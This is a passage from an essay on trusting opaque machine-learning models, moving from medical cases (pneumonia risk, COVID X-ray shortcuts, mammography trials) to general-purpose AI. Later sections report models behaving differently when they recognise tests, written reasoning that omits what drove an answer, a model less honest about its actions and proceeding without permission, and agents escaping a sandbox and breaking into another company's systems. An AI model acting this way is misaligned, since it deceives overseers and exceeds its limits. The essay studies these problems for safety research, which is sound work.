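where each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can look at on a graph, each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of facts, and b sets the average. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A patient with a score of −2.2 has a 10 per cent risk. If a fever above 41.5 degrees adds one point, the score rises to −1.2 and the risk to 23 per cent.

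With 46 single facts and 10 pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.858. Logistic regression scored 0.843, while random forests and boosted trees, which produce models that are hard to read, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model need not be less accurate.

This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see that on its graph and delete the term. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both patterns. The heart rate graph showed that the data had no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

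Someone who can read a model still can't tell from it which patterns are causal. The risk jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and again at 86, which might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves causally. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew, and a more plausible error would be easier to miss. Doctors also have to use judgement to set the corrected value for asthma, because too few of the asthmatics in the records went without intensive care to estimate it from the data.

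### X-ray networks that recognised where an image came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what they had learned. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore distinguished images with COVID-19 from those without.

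The networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out Spanish images but badly on images from the original sources. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

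The researchers altered the images to find out what the networks relied on. X-rays usually carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and the markers looked different in the two sources. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the "positive" marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds significantly less. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

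Testing in another hospital may not reveal every shortcut. Patients' positions differed in similar ways in both datasets, so a network could have used this cue in Spain too. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from either source. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, recognising sex would improve the predictions without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, warned that such shortcuts could lead to wrong diagnoses if hospitals used the models.

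Later work found that the problem depends partly on who collects the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcuts also occur outside COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

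### What a heat map can hide

Developers often try to make an opaque network trustworthy by adding an explanation after training. For images, this is usually a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the network's answer. One simple method calculates, for each pixel xᵢ,

|∂S/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast the network's score S changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. If the brightest part of the map lies over the lungs, a doctor may conclude that the network has examined the lungs for disease.

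In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the connection strengths in a network trained to recognise objects with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map of its reasons should have changed completely. Some methods passed this test, but the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed and still showed a clear outline of the object. The method was largely tracing the edges in the picture, which do not depend on what the network has learned.

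Even a method that passes this test shows only where a network is sensitive, not what it responds to. The sharpness of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network that relied on sharpness could produce a reassuring map that highlights the lungs. Heat maps are more useful as a source of guesses that people can test. DeGrave's maps often highlighted the side markers, and swapping the markers confirmed that the networks used them.

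### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always agreed with the opaque model would be an interpretable model that could replace it. An explanation that agrees for only 90 per cent of patients is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a doctor may not know which patients those are. Rudin also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. The pneumonia results support her on this.

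Rudin's position is harder to apply to X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a graph of its effect would be useless. Her group has built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and show the doctor which ones matched. The doctor can check whether the matches look sensible, but may still not know why the network judged two parts similar.

Readable models can also become too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined its predictions for three patients, looking at the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk. A doctor can check a single prediction this way but could miss a dangerous pattern that affects only patients with a rare condition, as could happen with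 a neural network.

Rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque also leads to more errors. In the 1990s comparison, an AUC of 0.77 meant that logistic regression ranked a patient who died as lower risk than one who survived in 23 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 14 for the network. The project accepted those extra errors to avoid hidden ones. That was reasonable when nobody could tell how much of the network's advantage came from patterns like the one for asthma, but it would be harder to defend if a trial had shown that the network saved lives.

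### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex London, also writing in 2019, pointed out that doctors have long used treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London argues that it can be enough to show that a model is accurate and reliable for a particular task. A plausible explanation can even mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial, patients who took them were more likely to die.

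However, the comparison with drugs requires more than accuracy on held-out patients. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas a held-out test measures only how well a model predicts outcomes for patients whose care was decided without it. By the standards of a drug trial, nobody had yet validated the pneumonia network for deciding whom to admit. London's argument is strongest if "validated" means someone has tested the decisions people make with the model.

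Researchers have since run such tests. In Sweden's MASAI trial, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44 per cent fewer readings.

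Finding more cancers is not always better, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on old mammograms, though it covers only one way of using one system in one country's screening programme.

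A trial's result may also stay valid for less time for a model than for a drug. A drug's molecule stays the same, but hospitals buy new scanners and developers update the model's software. Doctors' skills may change too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, a hospital that switched the AI off would not simply return to its earlier standard of care.

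### Trusting a reliable process

London's view leaves open what counts as enough evidence when there is no trial. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a general answer for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) explains that a person is justified in believing a result from a reliable simulation, even if they can't follow how the simulation produced it. The idea also applies to machine learning.

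Reliability here means more than accuracy. Other evidence for it includes checks that the program does what its designers intended, tests of whether small changes upset its results, its record in earlier uses, and the judgement of experts. Swapping the markers on X-rays is a test of this kind, so a careful reliabilist would not have trusted the COVID-19 networks for their accuracy alone.

Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the account does not tell users how to weigh these kinds of evidence or for which cases a model is reliable. They mention a network for climate models that stopped being accurate once the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. The pneumonia network may likewise have been a reliable basis for believing that a patient would survive under the usual care, but not that the patient would survive at home. Only someone who knew how doctors had treated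 the patients could tell which belief the network's record supported. People can therefore rely on a network without understanding how it works, but they still need to understand where its data came from.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado set a stricter standard, under which trust in a simulation must rest on established theory as well as on empirical evidence and good engineering. That seems too strict for screening decisions. No established theory explains how the MASAI system turns pixels into a risk score, but the evidence that women do well when radiologists use it is better than the evidence for many accepted medical practices. Theory matters more when there is no trial, or when a hospital wants to use a model on patients unlike those in the trial.

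### Sullivan on what blocks understanding

A doctor who has good reason to rely on a model may still want to know whether it helps anyone understand the disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the disease, rather than the model's opacity.

She begins with a completely transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had more than 70 per cent of the other kind among its neighbours. The coins soon separated into clusters, which showed that cities could become segregated even if people had only mild preferences about their neighbours. But the model could not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers found evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

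Sullivan then compares two medical networks that she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient was trained on the hospital records of about 700,000 people and predicted which of 78 diseases a patient would develop, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is little help in predicting who will develop it. For other diseases, the network may therefore have relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered. Doctors often order a test because they already suspect the disease, so the network would be predicting the diagnosis partly from their suspicions.

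The other network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that links the appearance of a mole to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks that this network can help doctors understand why they should remove a particular mole for testing, at least on white skin, which most of its training images showed. Deep Patient shows that many diseases can be predicted from medical records, but doesn't explain why a particular person falls ill. Since the two networks are equally opaque, she concludes that the difference in understanding comes from the evidence connecting each network to the diseases it predicts.

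The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but opacity can still make link uncertainty harder to reduce. In the pneumonia project, people knew to investigate the link between asthma and survival because they could see it in a readable model. If Deep Patient were readable, its developers could have checked directly whether it relied on the ordering of tests instead of inferring this from a failure. Sullivan also accepts that people need some idea of how a network works. She thinks heat maps and similar methods can provide enough of one, though Adebayo's experiment shows that this depends on the method.

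### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart has a more basic objection. Strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in a disease would reduce link uncertainty, but might not explain anything. He lists five conditions a person must meet to understand why something happened, and considers someone who has trained and successfully used a network but knows little about how it works internally.

| Condition for understanding | Difficulty for someone who only runs the network |
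|---|---|
| E: there is an explanation, without irrelevant information | They can't tell whether the network contains one |
| T: the explanation is true, or at least fits the main observations | Successful predictions may have another source, such as correlations |
| B1: the person accepts the explanation | They can accept only that there is one somewhere in the network |
| B2: the person can reason with it, for example about slightly different cases | They can rerun the network but not work out the answer themselves |
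| J: the person has good reason to accept it | They usually need to know already which factors matter |

By these conditions, a doctor who uses Deep Patient does not understand why a patient is likely to develop schizophrenia. To get closer, the doctor would at least have to find out which parts of the patient's record led to the prediction. Even the melanoma network falls short, because it may help explain why a doctor should test a mole but not why its cells became cancerous. Sullivan could answer that both explanations are useful and that she never claimed the network provided the second. The disagreement would then be largely about what people want explained.

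Beisbart accepts that researchers can learn about causes by running a network many times and changing one input at a time, but only if that input does not vary with another cause missing from the data. The pneumonia data did not meet this condition, because the records included patients' symptoms and test results but not their later treatment, which varied with asthma. A researcher who changed "no asthma" to "asthma" for a typical patient would have seen the predicted risk fall, and might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would already have to know a good deal about the correct explanation.

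### Trusting a decision and understanding a disease

The MASAI trial gives radiologists good reason to trust the AI system's scores when deciding which mammograms need a second reader. The scores don't help them understand why one woman developed a tumour and another did not, but they don't need to know this to make the decision well. It would therefore be a mistake to reject the system for this purpose because it fails Beisbart's conditions.

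In sickle-cell disease, by contrast, researchers have known the cause since the 1950s. A change to a single amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes red blood cells stiff and curved when oxygen is low, and the cells then block small blood vessels. This explanation meets Woodward's criterion, since it implies that giving patients working haemoglobin should relieve the disease, and treatments based on this idea succeed. But some people with the same mutation have frequent attacks of severe pain while others have few, and doctors can't reliably predict from the mechanism which patients will be worst affected. A doctor deciding how closely to monitor a patient might do better with an opaque model, provided someone has tested what happens to patients when doctors follow its advice.

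## Trusting general-purpose AI systems

Hospitals can run a trial of a system that reads mammograms because the system does one job and the women in the trial are much like those it will screen later. A general-purpose language model has no fixed job. The same model may explain algebra to a student and rewrite a company's billing software. Many of these models now work as agents, which use tools to run programs, search the web, edit files and send messages, often for hours without a person checking each step.

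The developer of a general-purpose AI system can't test it on a random sample of next year's requests, because nobody knows what people will ask for or which tools they will connect. There is also no independent theory of what the model should do, so people have to judge cases one at a time, such as which files an agent should delete when someone asks it to tidy up a project. Hakim and Masanam, by contrast, could recognise a wrong answer because they knew from physics how the wind should turn around an area of low pressure.

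### From test results to trust

Someone who relies on a model because it did well in tests is making an argument with three premises:

1. The model behaved acceptably in the tests.
2. The tests were similar to the situations it will meet in use.
3. The model behaves in a test as it would in a similar situation in use.

Even if all three premises are true, the number of tests limits how strongly they support the conclusion that the model will behave acceptably in use. If a model fails at random in a share p of its tasks, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 10,000 tests without a failure are good evidence only that the model fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that carried out ten million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. This is acceptable if the failures are clumsy sentences,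 but not if they are deleted medical records.

Testing relies on the assumption that tests resemble actual use, which fails under distribution shift. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations, for example by removing an older model's last reply and having the new model write another. But these tests cover only what people already ask older models to do.

A language model might behave differently in a test than in use, because the test is part of its input and its training text includes descriptions of how people test AI. The earlier cases didn't raise this problem. A weather network, for example, receives the same kind of numbers whether or not anyone is scoring its forecast.

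### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to assess the model. The AUC for telling the two kinds of transcript apart, the same measure as for the pneumonia models, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

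A hypothetical case shows how much an AUC in this range could matter. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 per cent of tests but mistakes 20 per cent of real conversations for tests, which gives an AUC of 0.8. If it misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real, it could misbehave in 20 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real conversations. Misbehaviour would then be four times as common in use as in tests. The gap could be much larger if the model misbehaves only when it assigns a very low probability to being tested.

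Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores do not show how often a model would consider the question without being asked. They treat the scores as an upper limit on that frequency, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on the material. When models judged a common set of real conversations, they all found those written by Claude models the most natural, and the model that had written the conversation accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the answers.

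Models also sometimes mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. In tests for scheming, or secretly working against the developer's aims, Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed this possibility in up to a third of runs. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

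In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions. The models then took far fewer covert actions in tests, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Models that recognised a possible test were less likely to act covertly, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

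Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models were more deceptive when prompts looked like a benchmark than in natural conversations, and the difference was greater for larger models. So someone who knows only that a model can recognise tests can't tell whether to adjust its results up or down.

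Researchers with access to a model's internals can investigate this directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in the internal activity of all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with the orbit networks, this shows only that the information is present. But according to Li and colleagues, several groups have altered the activity linked to test awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour also changed. A developer could therefore suppress this activity, repeat the safety tests and see whether the model behaves worse. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because they can only send the models text.

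### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, a person or another program can read this and stop it. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can also use the text like scratch paper and return to earlier steps. But a model can solve an easy problem in the computation that produces a single word, and then its written reasoning may have little to do with how it got the answer.

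In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. Adding the hint was an intervention in Woodward's sense, so there is little doubt that it influenced the answers. A model can use a hint without mentioning it in writing. Its written reasoning may be more complete on long tasks, where it needs to keep track of many steps.

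Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by accident. If they reward the model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write that way without changing its behavior. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the programs that grade a model during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

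Gizmodo reported that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra did better than its predecessor on most tests of whether it respects limits, but those results are harder to interpret if people can learn less from what the model writes. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning.

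Some safety experts worry more about later models. They told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design might encourage other companies to build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, until people can't read any of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also trace a model's internal computation, as Nanda and colleagues did with the network that learned modular addition. This is much harder in large models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each of the model's units takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million "features",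 patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table indicates that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

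When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the standard school method. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in its internal activity. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that gives it no access to the method it uses. The false explanation was therefore not necessarily an attempt to deceive. A user who checked it would find each step correct and still misunderstand how the model got its answer.

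The researchers also found the addition-table feature active where nobody had asked for a sum, such as in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The model used the feature for 6 and 9 to predict the year's last digit. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence for their account, which correctly predicted the effect of a change in a very different context.

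In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B also uses circles, both for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A circle with ten positions would track a number's last digit, so these accounts may partly describe the same method as Claude's addition table. They may also describe different methods, and the work on small networks showed that more than one explanation can pass the same tests.

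Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing, and the method doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Partial tracing can reveal a fault, such as a model's explanation of its answer that doesn't match how it computed the answer. It can't show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users, because that tendency could be in the untraced part.

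### Safety cases

No single source of evidence seems strong enough to justify trust, so some developers want to combine several sources in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

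A safety case for training an agent might claim that the agent will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. The developer could support this by arguing that the agent will rarely try to break out, that it can't reach the internet if it does try, and that monitors will catch it if it gets through. Each step needs its own evidence, and a critic can say which step is weak. If each of the three safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together in

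0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of cases, or one in a thousand. If the failures have a common cause, the figure could be as high as one in ten. An agent that recognises when people are watching might behave well in the alignment tests and also avoid the monitors, so a safety case that multiplied those two figures would be far too optimistic.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Aircraft engineers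 also have a theory of how metal weakens under repeated loads, with constants they can measure on a test bench, while nobody has a comparable theory of when an agent will exceed its instructions.

OpenAI's proposal covers how developers train, contain and monitor a model. They should track whether the model recognises tests, set limits beyond which training can't continue, and store logs of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior executives would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

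These guidelines would make it harder for a company to ignore a warning, but the reviewers work for the company whose model they are judging. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once employees or customers use the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

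### Can testing and monitoring be enough?

Current company policies rely mostly on testing and safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. Companies test for dangerous abilities before release, and typically also during training and after release. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

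OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes introducing a model in stages, with a safety review before each new stage. The company first trains and tests the model without live internet access, then lets employees use it, and finally releases it to the public. Staged use is the nearest thing to a drug trial for a system without a fixed task, since each stage shows how the model behaves when people rely on it for real work. According to computational reliabilism, a good enough record from these stages could justify trusting the model even if nobody can follow its workings.

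Testing has also stopped at least one release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI did not need to trace the model's computation to find this out. But the tests would not have revealed the problem if the model had behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

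Supporters of monitoring can cite a test OpenAI ran after a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

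The replay is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what had gone wrong. An incident in September was a better test. A model in training found a fault in the network's settings and reached the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Still, a record of quick detections doesn't show how many escapes went undetected.

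Lindsey and colleagues argue that not knowing how models work becomes less satisfactory as models grow more capable and people use them for more things. One reason to understand a model is that, unlike a drug, it can influence the evidence gathered when it is tested. Another is that some failures can't be reversed. Staged use relies on learning from small failures, so it gives little protection if the first serious failure comes only when a model is powerful enough to do lasting damage.

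The practical objection to requiring people to understand how a model works before relying on it is that they could not use any current model. The best methods explain only part of what happens, and only on a minority of prompts. Some people would accept not using the most powerful systems until they are understood, but the requirement seems too strict for most uses. For example, a programmer who reviews an agent's changes and can undo them doesn't need to know how the agent wrote them.

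Partly understanding a model can also make testing it more reliable. OpenAI's monitoring already begins with probes of a model's internal activity, before other models review its reasoning and actions. To suppress a model's awareness of a test, researchers must find one signal and show that changing it affects behaviour, which is much easier than tracing everything the model does. If the model behaves equally well with the signal suppressed, researchers have better reason to believe it would behave that way in use. The evidence is still incomplete, because the model may also represent the test in a way they have not found.

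OpenAI's leaders have since accepted part of the case for insight. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. To take its models past the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria that focus on whether people can monitor them. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't check the perplexity values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.
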